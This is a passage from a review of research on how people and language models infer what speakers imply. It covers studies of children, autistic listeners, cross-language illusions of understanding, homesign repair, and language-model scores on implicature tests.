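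In *Understanding implicature as an inner simulation of the speaker's context retrieval*, Tokimoto and Tokimoto (2025) doubt that listeners reason through a chain of steps like Searle's. In one of their Japanese dialogues, two people arrange to meet at a fountain. Asked whether he knows the place, the speaker says, "The fountain is famous", meaning yes. If the plan was to meet in "the square" instead, a listener reasoning in steps needs an extra one, that the fountain is in the square, and this should show up in the brain's electrical activity. Tokimoto and Tokimoto found no significant difference for dialogues like this one. They did find one when the reply concerned the speaker's past, as when someone back from a week's trip says that Hokkaido is heaven. They interpret the pattern, which included more signalling to a region associated with memory, as the listener imagining the speaker searching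 their memories. This interpretation goes beyond what the brain recordings show, and the lack of a difference in the fountain dialogues could also mean that the effect of one extra step is too small to detect.

*Mindreading in Conversation* proposes that people mostly just monitor what others know and don't know, which is simpler than building a full model of their minds. On this account, they work out what someone wrongly believes only for certain purposes, such as deceiving, arguing or sorting out a misunderstanding about words. Jonathan's remark fits this account quite well. Trott and Bergen modeled their stories on false-belief tests, but a reader only has to remember that Jonathan was in the shop when the light came on, and doesn't have to represent his mistaken belief that the heater works.

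## How the ability develops and differs between people

If Jonathan's listener only has to remember who saw the warning light, children should understand some hints before they can represent a mistaken belief. Children are also still learning the facts and customs that adults take for granted, so researchers can see which gaps in that knowledge hold them back. Autistic people provide another test, because a long-standing theory attributes autism to a difficulty with theory of mind and predicts that autistic listeners will miss much of what speakers imply.

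### Before the age of four

Two-year-olds already act on customary requests such as "Why don't you put the chair in the house?", according to earlier work reviewed in *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism* (Marocchini, Di Paola and colleagues, 2021). This is weak evidence that they infer what the speaker means, because the sentence names the action and a child may simply carry it out. Messages that don't name what the communicator wants are a better test.

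In *One-year-olds comprehend the communicative intentions behind gestures in a hiding game*, Behne, Carpenter and Michael Tomasello (not the Tomasello who reviewed the brain studies) studied 60 children aged 14 to 24 months. An adult hid a toy and then pointed or looked meaningfully at its container. To find the toy, a child had to follow the gesture and see that it was relevant to the search. But the gesture indicated the toy's location directly, so the child had little left to infer.

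Schulze and Tomasello (2015), in *18-month-olds comprehend indirect communicative acts*, tested a longer inference. During a game, a child of 18 or 26 months needed a toy that was inside a container. The child and the experimenter both knew that a key would open it. In one condition, the experimenter held the key up to the child. In another, she moved it by accident, which drew the child's attention to it. In a third, she deliberately held it up, but only to inspect it herself. At both ages, children took the key as a request to fetch the toy only when she was showing it to them.

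The comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that seeing a key reminds a child of the container, because the children saw the key every time. It suggests that toddlers already make Grice's distinction between what someone shows them and what they merely notice. Their task was easier than Alan's, though, because they already wanted the toy, so the "request" was for something they were trying to do anyway.

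In research on young children, the closest example to Barb's reply comes from *3-year-old children make relevance inferences in indirect verbal communication* (Schulze, Grassmann and Tomasello, 2013). Its first two studies, with 32 three-year-olds, used requests such as "I find Xs good". In the third, 52 people (three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults) watched two puppets at breakfast. The experimenter offered cereal or toast, one puppet answered, "The milk's all gone", and the participant had to hand over the food that puppet wanted.

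The reply mentions neither food, and a child who merely associated milk with cereal would choose wrongly. Three-year-olds chose correctly 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so if children who don't understand pick at random, they understood about a third of the replies. *How do 3-year-olds use relevance inferencing to interpret indirect speech?* (Abbot-Smith, Schulze and colleagues, 2022) reports that British children aged three and a half to four, tested with a video version, chose correctly 69% of the time in one study and 74.5% in another. *Socio-cognitive engagement (but not socioeconomic status) predicts preschool children's language* (Schulze and Saalbach, 2021) reports that in a German version, four- and six-year-olds together correctly interpreted about 95% of direct replies but only 67% of indirect ones. Children can therefore make some of these inferences at an early age,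 but they do so unreliably for years.

It is less clear that these children think about the puppet's intention. A child might reason that cereal needs milk, that there is none, and that breakfast will have to be toast. She would reach the same answer if she saw an empty carton and nobody spoke. Unlike the experiment with the key, the breakfast task doesn't distinguish reasoning about what the puppet meant from reasoning about the facts alone.

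### Why other tests give later ages

Children typically begin to pass false-belief tests between four and six. In a standard test, Antonio leaves a book on a table, Sonia moves it to a drawer while he is away, and the child has to say where Antonio will look for it. Children also seem to have trouble understanding some hints until about the same age. In a study that Marocchini and colleagues review, children correctly interpreted remarks such as "Excuse me, I am studying" (meant as a request to stop making noise) 38% of the time before the age of three, 43% at around five and 68% at six or seven.

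Children can also be late to infer "not all" from "some". In an experiment by Anna Papafragou and Julien Musolino, most Greek-speaking five-year-olds accepted the statement that some of the horses had jumped over a fence when all of them had. Adults mostly rejected it.

Part of the explanation is probably how much each task leaves the child to work out. The breakfast puppets have two foods in front of them and a question to answer, so the child only has to choose between the foods. A child who hears "Excuse me, I am studying" must work out the action herself. With "some", she has to notice that the speaker could have said "all", and she may notice this and still accept the sentence because it is literally true. Wilson and Katsos (2021), in *Pragmatic, linguistic and cognitive factors in young children's development*, argue that researchers need to test several kinds of implicature together,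 which would make such comparisons much safer than comparing ages across separate studies.

False-belief tests may measure more than children need to infer what a speaker means. In the breakfast task, the child has to work out which food the puppet wants, and no one holds a false belief. Well before children understand false beliefs, they understand that other people have different desires and that people don't know what they haven't seen. Even infants may keep track of who knows what. In *Communicative mind-reading in preverbal infants*, 13-month-olds watched two unfamiliar agents exchange sequences of tones. When the sequences varied, the infants treated the exchange as a transfer of useful information from the agent who had it to the one who needed it. They did not do so when the agents repeated identical signals, which can't carry new information.

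Abbot-Smith and colleagues tested which abilities correlate with success on the breakfast task. In their first study, 40 children also answered general knowledge questions, such as what people use to stay dry in the rain, and took tests of grammar and theory of mind. The theory-of-mind tests covered desires, knowledge and beliefs, and included a game of hiding a coin in one hand. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.50 with understanding the replies, and the coin game had a correlation of 0.33. When the researchers analyzed all the measures together, only general knowledge was still a reliable predictor.

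This fits the importance of world knowledge in every account of Barb's reply, but it doesn't show that children misunderstand replies because they lack knowledge. A child who knows more facts may just have had more conversations. In the second study, half of the 32 children first watched silent clips meant to supply the knowledge, such as a man pouring milk on cereal. They understood the replies no better than the others, but they also did no better on questions about milk and cereal afterwards, so the clips had not taught them anything.

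Conversation may also improve theory of mind, which makes any link between the two hard to interpret. Taumoepeau (2025), in *Pragmatics and Theory of Mind across cultures*, describes a training study in which children did better on theory-of-mind tasks after adults drew their attention to the different points of view in a conversation. This worked about as well as talking about deception or mental states, and combining both approaches worked best.

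### Autistic children and adults

Marocchini and colleagues tested whether autistic children, who tend to score lower on theory-of-mind tests, have particular trouble with the least direct requests. An experimenter told each child that she needed help redrawing a picture of a farm without looking at it. She asked for colours in three ways: "What colour is the grass?", "I don't remember the colour of the grass" and "The colour of the grass is hard to remember". Children heard four requests of each kind and scored a point each time they named the colour. Two false-belief tests gave a theory-of-mind score from 0 to 2.

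| Group | Direct (of 4) | Indirect (of 4) | Highly indirect (of 4) | Theory of mind (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 autistic children, 9–12 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.14 | 0.85 |
| 28 non-autistic children, 9–12 | 4.00 | 3.36 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| 19 non-autistic children, 5–6 | 3.32 | 3.58 | 3.26 | 0.63 |

The autistic children had much lower theory-of-mind scores than non-autistic children of their age but understood the hints about as well. Theory of mind predicted success only with the most indirect requests, and only among the older non-autistic children. Marocchini and colleagues suggest that those children worked out the speaker's intention, while the autistic and the younger children may have relied on simpler clues, such as the word "colour". In earlier research, autistic adults with a low mental age who heard "You shouldn't colour the house blue" tended to colour it blue.

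The finding about theory of mind is fragile. In the statistical model, each extra false-belief test passed went with about half a point more on the hardest requests among the older non-autistic children. But the statistically significant result was the difference between this relationship and the one in the autistic group. More than two-thirds of that difference comes from the autistic children, mainly because those with better theory of mind answered more of the *direct* questions. With 14 children in that group, a few inattentive ones could have produced this pattern.

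In a game where nearly every mention of colour is a request, a child can do well by naming a colour whenever she hears the word "colour". Kissine and colleagues (2015), in *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts*, avoided this problem by using the same sentence in two situations. When an adult said "Oh, he has no hat!" while an autistic child was dressing a Mr. Potato Head toy, the child put the hat on. When an adult said it about a picture, the child did not. The autistic children did better than the non-autistic children, but they were seven to twelve years old and the non-autistic children were only two or three.

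Frost, Nagano and Zane (2024), in *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention*, gave Trott and Bergen's stories, including the one about the broken heater, to 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic college students. Both groups used what the speaker knew similarly when interpreting the remark. When the speaker didn't know about the obstacle, autistic students interpreted the remark as a request 87% of the time and non-autistic students 83%. When the speaker knew, the figures were 14% and 11%.

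Students who scored higher on a test of judging emotions from photographs of eyes gave the expected answer more often, whichever group they belonged to. False-belief scores made no difference, but almost everyone had full marks. The link with the eyes test is less certain than it looks because the analysis treated each student's eight answers as if they came from different people. The sample was also unusual for a study of autism, since all the participants were at university and 14 of the 26 autistic students had diagnosed themselves. Autistic people who have more difficulty with language might respond differently.

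Wilson and Bishop (2020), in *Judging meaning*, gave 191 adults online tests of inference, social understanding and vocabulary. The autistic participants knew more words than the others but did worse on the remaining tests, and substantially worse on implied meaning. The results suggested a more general difference in how people process information when judging communication, rather than the isolated difficulty with theory of mind that Wilson and Bishop had expected.

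Lower confidence doesn't seem to fully explain why autistic adults differ from other people in understanding implied meaning. Wilson and Bishop designed a second study to test whether autistic adults draw the same inferences as others but trust them less. The study, planned in *Registered report* (2020) and reported in *Stage 2 registered report*, compared implied meaning with judgements of grammar. Autistic people were less confident about implied meaning and gave the expected answer less often, but the two groups did not differ significantly on grammar. Confidence and accuracy had almost the same weak correlation with a dislike of uncertainty (−0.25 and −0.24).

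These results are compatible with those of Frost and colleagues. Their stories stated the decisive fact about the speaker and offered two paraphrases to choose from. This leaves much less uncertainty than a remark in ordinary conversation does. The samples also differed.

### One-sided or mutual misunderstanding

Wilson and Bishop call the autistic participants' answers "non-normative" and put "inaccurate" in quotation marks. The wording matters because the expected answer to a question about implied meaning is usually what most people would infer, and most people are not autistic.

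On the traditional *deficit account*, autistic people misunderstand others because they have difficulty working out what others think, which the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen called "mindblindness". Its supporters can cite Wilson and Bishop's results, lower scores on false-belief tests, and studies in which autistic people had trouble with irony or with noticing when a speaker broke Grice's maxims. Autistic groups also did worse on a set of short stories involving lies, jokes and persuasion, and their scores were related to those on other theory-of-mind tests. Critics reply that complicated wording and unfamiliar tasks produce many of these gaps.

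In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because they differ in how they communicate and what they expect. He called this the *double empathy problem*. His account predicts that autistic people should communicate well with one another, whereas a deficit account predicts that two autistic people together should do worst of all.

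The evidence here favours Milton. *Do you feel me?* describes an experiment in which people passed information along a chain. Less information was lost in all-autistic or all-non-autistic chains than in mixed ones, and people in mixed chains also felt less rapport. According to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, non-autistic pairs felt more rapport when they looked at each other and made small responses such as "mm-hm", whereas autistic pairs felt more when they did these things less.

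Other findings fit Milton's account less well. *Do you feel me?* reports that non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than in other photographs, as the account predicts. But autistic people were just as poor at reading the autistic faces, which suggests that those expressions may be harder for anyone to read. *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* presents the two sides as contributing equally to poor conversations, but the chain experiment shows only that mixed groups do worse, not how much each side is responsible.

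Passing on information is also different from inferring something unstated. The evidence closest to implicature comes from interviews and opinion. *Intercultural Cognitive Pragmatics as a tool for understanding autism* (2026), an opinion article that rejects the deficit account, cites a study in which autistic participants described their own speech as direct and literal. They reported that non-autistic listeners heard irony or rudeness they hadn't intended. If so, those listeners were inferring an unstated meaning where there was none. A good test would have autistic and non-autistic people write the hints and replies as well as interpret them, with the right answer being what the writer meant.

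### Differences between cultures

Nearly all the evidence comes from Europe and North America. One exception is Leipzig University's *Does the understanding of intentions in communicative acts depend on cultural socialization?*, a project that gave a version of the breakfast task to German and Chinese children aged four and six. In both countries, older children did better, and direct replies were easier to understand than indirect ones. The children also judged a visual illusion in which surrounding shapes distort how large a circle looks. The surrounding shapes affected the Chinese children more, and how much children were affected was related to how well they understood indirect replies. Comparing two countries on one task is not enough to show that culture is the cause.

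There is more evidence on how adults talk to children, but most of it concerns theory of mind. Taumoepeau reports that Dutch caregivers tended to name things and ask about them, whereas families in Mozambique gave more instructions. In another comparison, parents' talk about mental states accounted for the difference between New Zealand and Iranian children on false-belief tests. Experience of conversation may also help children understand indirect replies. Schulze and Saalbach found that four-year-olds in larger households understood them better, while parents' income and education made no reliable difference. This finding is only a correlation, but Salter, Bannard and Fricke (2025), in *Learning mechanisms influencing infants’ early socio-pragmatic abilities*, report causal evidence from infancy. They randomly assigned carers of six-month-olds to a programme about communication or one about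 health. By 12 months, infants in the first group were making more attempts to communicate.

In some societies people avoid commenting on what others think. The opinion article on autism reports that many Samoan children don't pass theory-of-mind tests until they are six to eight, and that speakers of Mopan Maya, a language of Central America, judge whether a statement is true by its literal accuracy, whatever the speaker intended. People who are reluctant to discuss what others think may still be able to infer what they intend. If Samoan four-year-olds understood "The milk's all gone" as well as German four-year-olds do, that would be good evidence that the inference doesn't depend on the skills that false-belief tests measure.

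Tone of voice, which can determine what a speaker implies, also varies between languages. *Recognizing social communicative intentions in the voice*, a conference abstract, compares German and Chinese listeners. Both groups could recognise some intentions from tone of voice in the other language because the two languages share some cues, but habits from their own language partly misled them.

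## Guessing intentions without a shared language

If Barb had answered Alan in a language he doesn't know, he would have lost most of his evidence. He couldn't have learned that she had to work, so he couldn't have used that to infer whether she was going to the party. He would still have had his own question, his knowledge of Barb, and the sound of her voice. A reluctant "no" probably sounds reluctant in many languages, so he might have guessed some of what she meant. Experiments suggest that listeners in this position understand a little of what speakers mean and greatly overestimate how much they understand.

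### Twelve phrases in Mandarin

Lau, Geipel and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, most of them in Beijing. In each pair, a speaker and a listener sat back to back, so the listener could hear but not see the speaker. In each of 12 rounds, both saw an ambiguous phrase with four possible meanings. For example, a person might ask "What have you been up to?" to hint at infidelity, show suspicion that someone was planning a surprise, express anger that they were half an hour late, or find out how they had been. The speaker received one of the four meanings at random and tried to say the phrase so that the listener would pick that meaning. Both had an incentive to succeed.

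After each phrase, the listener chose a meaning and said whether he thought he had chosen correctly. The speaker said whether she thought he had, and whether someone who knew no Chinese could choose correctly from a recording. The researchers then played the recordings to 120 native English speakers from America, each of whom heard one of the speakers.

| Listeners | Chose the intended meaning | Listeners thought they had | Speakers thought they had |
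|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin speakers | 44% | 85% | 70% |
| Americans who knew no Chinese | 35% | 65% | 50% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. If everyone who failed to recognise an intention guessed at random, the Mandarin speakers recognised about a quarter of the intentions and the Americans about an eighth.

The *illusion of understanding* is the gap between how often speakers or listeners think a message got across and how often it did. Mandarin listeners overestimated their understanding by 41 percentage points and American listeners by 30. Speakers overestimated the Mandarin listeners' understanding by 26 points and the Americans' by 15. Both speakers and listeners allowed for the missing language by giving estimates 20 points lower for the Americans, although accuracy was only 9 points lower. The estimates were still too high because they started so far above actual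 accuracy.

People were overconfident, and they felt hardly less sure when they were wrong. Across the 12 phrases, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.17 for the Mandarin listeners and 0.15 for the Americans. For speakers, it was 0.23 when they judged the Mandarin listeners and 0.09 when they judged the Americans. When a speaker and an American listener both thought the meaning had got across, they were wrong 58% of the time.

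Alan would have had to work out what the words meant, but the Americans read an English version of each phrase and of its four possible meanings. Since the phrase fitted all four, they could identify the intended one only from the speaker's voice. The 35% therefore measures how well people match a foreign tone of voice to a short list of messages. Without the list, they would have had to think of the messages themselves, the step that Grice's pattern leaves out.

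The Mandarin speakers' 44% is also a poor guide to how often people understand each other in ordinary life. The phrases came without a preceding question or a situation, and the speaker was expressing a meaning chosen at random, not one she had her own reason to convey. Participants in Boux and Pulvermüller's experiment, who had a question and some knowledge of vegetarians to go on, interpreted more than nine in ten indirect replies correctly. It is therefore unsurprising that the voice alone was weak evidence, but more surprising that people who had nothing else to go on thought they were doing well.

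### Listening to a related language

Recognising some of the words might make people better judges of their own understanding. An Italian who hears a Spanish friend say "Te amo mi amigo" can tell that it means "I love you, my friend", since the Italian is almost the same. He may also realise that he can't tell whether she is confessing her love or enjoying his jokes. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) tested whether Italians recognise this limit to their understanding.

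They recorded native speakers of Spanish and of the Northern Jiangsu dialect of Chinese, which is related to Mandarin. The 12 sentences again had four meanings each. "What time is it?", for example, could show impatience to leave, ordinary curiosity, flirtation, or surprise at how quickly the time had gone. The listeners were 116 Italians and 296 Mandarin speakers. Each was randomly assigned to hear one of the two languages and read translations, as the Americans had. For comparison, 259 native Spanish speakers also heard the Spanish recordings.

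| Listeners | Language they heard | Right | Thought they were right | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spanish | 42% | 89% | 48 |
| Italian | Spanish | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| Italian | Northern Jiangsu | 26% | 54% | 28 |
| Mandarin | Northern Jiangsu | 30% | 83% | 53 |
| Mandarin | Spanish | 32% | 77% | 45 |

Both the Italians and the Mandarin speakers overestimated themselves more with the language closer to their own. The Italians understood the Spanish speakers better than the Chinese speakers, whom they understood no better than chance, but their estimate of their success rose almost twice as much as their actual success. The Mandarin speakers did no better with the related dialect but thought they had. People usually overestimate themselves most on hard tasks, but that can't explain these results, because the Italians overestimated themselves more on the easier task.

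Ren and colleagues argue that familiar words make listeners more confident, and that this confidence produces the larger illusion. Listeners rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and once the analysis took these ratings into account, the closeness of the language no longer made a reliable difference. This is weaker support than it appears, because feeling confident in an answer and thinking it correct are nearly the same judgement, so one would be expected to account for the other.

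Factors other than the closeness of the languages also matter. The Mandarin speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish, a language remote from their own, by more than the Italians did. The Mandarin speakers were younger, and the researchers recruited them differently, so comparisons within each group are safer than comparisons between them.

The way the researchers asked about success may have enlarged the illusion in all these experiments. The Italians who heard the Chinese dialect gave an average confidence of 3.5, below the middle of the scale, yet said they had answered correctly for 54% of the sentences. People who have just picked the answer that seemed best out of four may say it is right because they chose it, even if they aren't sure of it. They might have claimed fewer correct answers if they had estimated their score out of 12 at the end.

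### Why people overestimate

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, first documented the illusion, among speakers and listeners who shared a language. Their 40 speakers read out sentences such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", trying to convey which of the two had the gun. The speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous. According to a University of Chicago news report, Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, listeners misunderstood 39% of the time. Speakers failed to notice 46% of these misunderstandings, but when the listener had understood, they wrongly suspected a misunderstanding only 12% of the time. (The report describes the 46% as the share of supposed successes that were failures, but that would mean listeners understood less often when speakers expected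 success than when they didn't.) The figures imply that speakers thought they had been understood about 72% of the time, when the true rate was 61%.

One explanation is the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of imagining not knowing what one knows. A speaker who says "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", meaning that the man is on the bicycle, hears an obvious pause after "woman" that her listener doesn't hear. Similarly, people who write a sarcastic email "hear" the sarcasm as they type and expect the reader to notice it.

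Keysar and Henly tested this by playing the recordings to other people and telling them what the speaker meant. These overhearers did not systematically overestimate, although they had the same knowledge as the speaker and should have overestimated too. Keysar suggested that speaking also matters, because it gives people an illusion of control, like that of a gambler who thinks his lottery ticket has a better chance because he chose the numbers. The speakers were more realistic about sentences in which a single word, such as "letter", was ambiguous, perhaps because they could see that no intonation would tell the listener whether it meant mail or part of the alphabet.

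Speakers overestimate how well they are understood even more when they know the listener well. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) wrote the ambiguous phrases that the later experiments adapted, and tested them on 60 students in close couples or friendships and on 24 married couples. Two pairs sat in a circle facing outwards, and each person in turn said ten phrases to the other three. Speakers expected their spouses to understand far more than strangers did, but the spouses, who had been married for 14 years on average, did not understand significantly more. The students' friends did slightly better than strangers. With only 12 sessions of married couples, the experiment could have missed a similarly small advantage for spouses, but it could hardly have missed one as large as the speakers expected.

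Listeners made a similar mistake in another experiment by Savitsky and colleagues, which used the grid of objects that Keysar and others use to study points of view. A director said "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse, while the listener could also see a toy mouse that the director couldn't. Listeners looked at the toy about equally often whether the director was a friend or a stranger, but they reached for it or moved it in 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger. The researchers conclude that people "let down their guard" with those they know, and check less carefully whether they see things the same way. Listeners may also check less carefully when a speaker's language is related to their own.

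None of this explains why listeners overestimate how well they understand a stranger, since they don't know the intention and aren't controlling anything. Ren and colleagues suggest that once listeners have settled on one meaning, they don't think enough about whether the speaker meant another. We would expect this of listeners who follow Wilson and Sperber's procedure and stop at the first satisfactory reading. Stopping there is usually sensible, but it wasn't in these experiments, because all four meanings were equally likely.

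### What a voice conveys by itself

Listeners do much better than the Americans' 35% when the intentions are simpler, so the voice may carry more between languages than that figure suggests. Bryant and Barrett (2007), in *Recognizing Intentions in Infant-Directed Speech*, recorded English-speaking mothers expressing prohibition, approval, comfort or a call for attention, first as if to their babies and then as if to an adult. The listeners were Shuar adults who didn't speak English. The Shuar are an indigenous people in Ecuador who live by hunting and gardening.

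*Baby Talk Is Universal*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Shuar listeners could tell whether a mother was addressing a baby or an adult 73% of the time. Bakalar's (2007) newspaper account, *Baby Talk Crosses Cultural Line*, adds that the eight mothers spoke without a script and that the 26 listeners identified the right intention for 75% of the baby talk and 64% of the adult speech. Random guessing among the four intentions would have been right 25% of the time. The listeners recognised prohibition in baby talk 86% of the time.

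The Shuar had no translation and still did far better than the Americans. The most likely reason is that the two experiments tested different intentions. A mother uses a sharp voice to stop a child from touching something and a soft one to comfort him, so her tone helps listeners guess what she means. No particular tone signals that someone suspects a surprise party. The comparison is only rough, since the Shuar experiment was small and its recordings were quite different.

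Listeners can also recognise emotions across languages. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, listeners who had to choose among five possibilities identified the emotion in a voice about 60% of the time overall, and did better than chance even with unfamiliar languages. In *Processing emotional prosody in a foreign language*, German and Hebrew speakers recognised anger, fear, happiness and sadness in each other's languages from *prosody*, the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech. Native listeners sometimes have an advantage. *Speak or shout?* found this advantage for Chinese listeners after only a fifth of a second of speech, but not for the other group it tested.

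Speakers reveal much of this unintentionally, as Barb's wavering voice reveals her nerves, so it isn't part of what they mean. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* found that people who speak different languages use the same vocal pattern to judge how certain and how honest a speaker is, with no advantage for native listeners. It suggests that the pattern comes from the physical effects of mental effort, not from a learned custom. A speaker can also put on an angry voice deliberately, as the participants in Beijing presumably did. Either way, a listener who hears the anger can pick the meaning about being half an hour late from a list of four, but without the list he doesn't know what the anger is about.

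### Signals without a code

The psychologist Jan Peter de Ruiter and colleagues developed the *tacit communication game*, a laboratory task in which two players must communicate without words or speech. Each player controls a shape on a shared grid, but only the sender sees where both shapes have to end up. She can move only her own shape, so she has to use its movements to show the other player where his belongs. A typical solution is to move her shape to his target position, pause there, and then continue to her own. She wouldn't need this detour just to reach her own target, so he can recognise it as a message.

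Nobody has taught the players that a pause means "here", but they know almost everything else from the setup of the game. Both know that the sender has something to communicate, that it is meant for the other player, and that it concerns a position on the grid. It is as if Alan knew that Barb's gesture must mean either "going" or "not going".

Outside the laboratory, when a deaf person and their hearing relatives don't know any sign language, they develop a system of gestures called *homesign*. In *Interactional foundations of language*, Levinson (2019) cites homesign and explorers' encounters with people whose speech they didn't know as evidence that people can communicate effectively without a language.

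Carrigan and Coppola (2017), in *Successful communication does not drive language development*, tested how well relatives understood the homesign of four deaf adults in Nicaragua, whose mothers had lived with them for at least 20 years. The deaf adults described short filmed events in homesign, and hearing siblings described the same events in Spanish. The mothers understood the homesign less well than the Spanish. Relatives who had begun communicating with the deaf person at a younger age understood more, but none understood as much as Carrigan and Coppola would expect of someone who had helped to create the system. Deaf users of American Sign Language who had never met the deaf adults understood the homesign descriptions better than the mothers did, so the descriptions were not at fault.

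The mothers watched recordings of the homesign but heard the Spanish live, which may have widened the gap in their comprehension. That difference hardly explains why strangers understood the homesign better than the mothers did. A lifetime of reading meaning from hands presumably helped the strangers, and the mothers' long acquaintance with the homesigners didn't make up for that advantage. Carrigan and Coppola did not ask the mothers how much they thought they had understood, so we can't tell whether they also overestimated their understanding.

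Yet over more than 20 years of visits, the researchers had watched these same deaf people discuss jokes, politics and their own feelings with family and friends. At home, a mother can see what her son is looking at, knows what happened yesterday, and can ask him what he means.

### Asking again

*Repair* is the work people do to fix problems of speaking, hearing or understanding. The listener often starts it. An open request, such as "Huh?", shows only that something went wrong. A restricted request, such as "Who?" or "You mean on Friday?", also shows which part the listener missed, so the speaker knows what to repeat or explain.

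Safar and de Vos (2022), in *Pragmatic competence without a language model*, analysed 2 hours and 24 minutes of conversation involving five homesigners in Bali. They found all the main kinds of request for clarification that speakers of established languages use, and a preference for restricted ones, which identify what was unclear. When one request didn't clear up the problem, the homesigners followed it with a more specific one. They and their companions also asked for clarification more often than people do in the spoken languages researchers have studied, as one would expect when signs are more ambiguous.

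Horton (2024) studied four pairs of signers from one family in Nebaj, Guatemala, who don't use the national sign language. One signer described something and the other had to find the match. Three of the four pairs showed the same preference for restricted requests. Byun and colleagues (2018) studied signers who were meeting for the first time and had no language in common. These signers expected trouble and marked the signs that might cause it, which invited the other person to say at once if they hadn't understood. The speakers in Beijing, by contrast, were too ready to believe they had been understood.

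Someone who asks "Who?" must know which part they have understood and expect the other person to supply the rest. Planer and Reed (2025), in *Interactive Repair in Homesign Reveals the Theory-of-Mind Abilities*, therefore take the homesigners' requests for clarification as evidence of a distinctively human theory of mind, though they think language adds something further. De Vos (2023), in *Cognitive pragmatics*, asks whether skill in communicating rests on language or comes before it. The requests are good evidence on this question too, because people who have had no established language to learn from can still manage a conversation much as everyone else does.

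The experiments on the illusion of understanding didn't allow repair. Lau and colleagues accept that their findings apply most directly to voicemails, emails and lectures, where nobody can interrupt, and only tentatively to conversation. A Beijing listener who could have asked "Are you annoyed with me?" would surely have scored better than 44%. But the phrases came with a warning that they were ambiguous, which people don't get in ordinary conversation. Lau and colleagues also point out that researchers who study repair seldom measure whether people understand each other correctly in the end, so nobody knows how much misunderstanding repair removes.

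The Beijing results allow a rough guess at the limit. Speaker and listener both thought they had succeeded on 61% of the phrases, but they were wrong about 48% of those. So on about 29% of all phrases, the listener had misunderstood and neither person had reason to ask. On another 27%, he had misunderstood but at least one of them had doubts. If they had always acted on those doubts, and always succeeded, he would have understood 71% of the phrases. In real conversations, later remarks can also expose a mistake, which might raise the figure further.

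The illusion of understanding seems to persist even among hospital doctors, who can talk to each other as much as they like. Lau and colleagues describe an earlier study in which interns going off duty told their replacements about their patients. For 60% of the patients, the replacement did not identify the information that the departing intern considered most important, though both thought the handover had gone well.

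Dingemanse and Enfield (2024), in *Interactive repair and the foundations of language*, argue that repair makes language robust, partly because people can use language to talk about language. But listeners can also misunderstand a request for repair. Lau and colleagues tell the story of a Mr Bassok, who was booking a ticket through a travel agent. She asked for his first initial and last name, and he began with "Y", which she heard as "why". "Because we need it for the reservation," she explained. He told her that Y was his initial and spelled out his surname, B-A-S-S-O-K. She heard the last two letters as "OK?", said OK, and sent him a ticket in the name of Y. Bass.

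## How well language models recover unstated meaning

A language model reading a conversation doesn't hear the speaker's voice, but it has the words, the preceding question and a great deal of general knowledge learned from text, which is almost all Alan needs to understand Barb. The Americans who listened to Mandarin were in nearly the opposite position, with a voice and a list of possible meanings but no situation to fit them to. Like them, the model usually has to choose a meaning without asking the speaker.

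### How the tests work

The simplest test uses indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used 600 of them from a collection of film dialogue. In one example, which is close to Barb's reply, Esther asks Juan, "Can you come to my party on Friday?", and he answers, "I have to work." The researchers wrote out each exchange twice, once ending with "which means no" and once with "which means yes". A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so it passed an item if it gave the correct version the higher probability. OpenAI didn't make these probabilities available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the researchers asked those models for a yes or a no. Such items are easy to score, but a model that guesses gets half of them right, and a wrong answer doesn't show how it misread the reply.

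Multiple-choice questions reveal more if each wrong answer is wrong in a different way. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, used a collection of such questions that experts had written. In one item from the collection, Lenny asks his date Bianka where she lives, and she says, "I live on the moon." The test-taker has to choose the reason for her reply:

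- She doesn't want Lenny to know her address (the correct answer).
- She is an alien (a literal reading).
- She is uneducated (an inference, but the wrong one).
- She is trying to make Lenny angry (a mere association with the scene).

The list helps the test-taker by supplying the first option, which a person on a real date would have to think of on their own.

In a free-response test, the model writes a reply to an indirect remark, and people rate the reply. This is closest to ordinary use, and the model has to work out the speaker's meaning itself. But clarity and friendliness also affect the ratings, so a high rating may have little to do with whether the model inferred what the speaker meant.

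### From guessing to the human average

On the yes-or-no items, twenty people averaged 86%. Models trained only to predict text did little better than chance, and the largest version of GPT-3 scored 58%. If GPT-3 guessed whenever it didn't know, it understood only about 15% of the replies. Further training on conversations didn't help; a chatbot trained this way scored 53%. *Instruction tuning*, in which developers train a model further on requests paired with good responses, did help. Most models whose training had a separate instruction for each example scored 70% to 72%, and GPT-4 scored 82%.

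The companies kept much of their training secret, so something other than instruction tuning could have caused part of the improvement. The cleanest comparison is between versions of a Cohere model before and after instruction tuning. When Ruis and colleagues showed both versions five solved examples, the tuned one scored 75% and the original 65%. *PUB* (2024), a benchmark covering several kinds of unstated meaning, found that instruction tuning clearly helped small models but made little difference to large ones. Large models may therefore pick up much of the ability from ordinary text.

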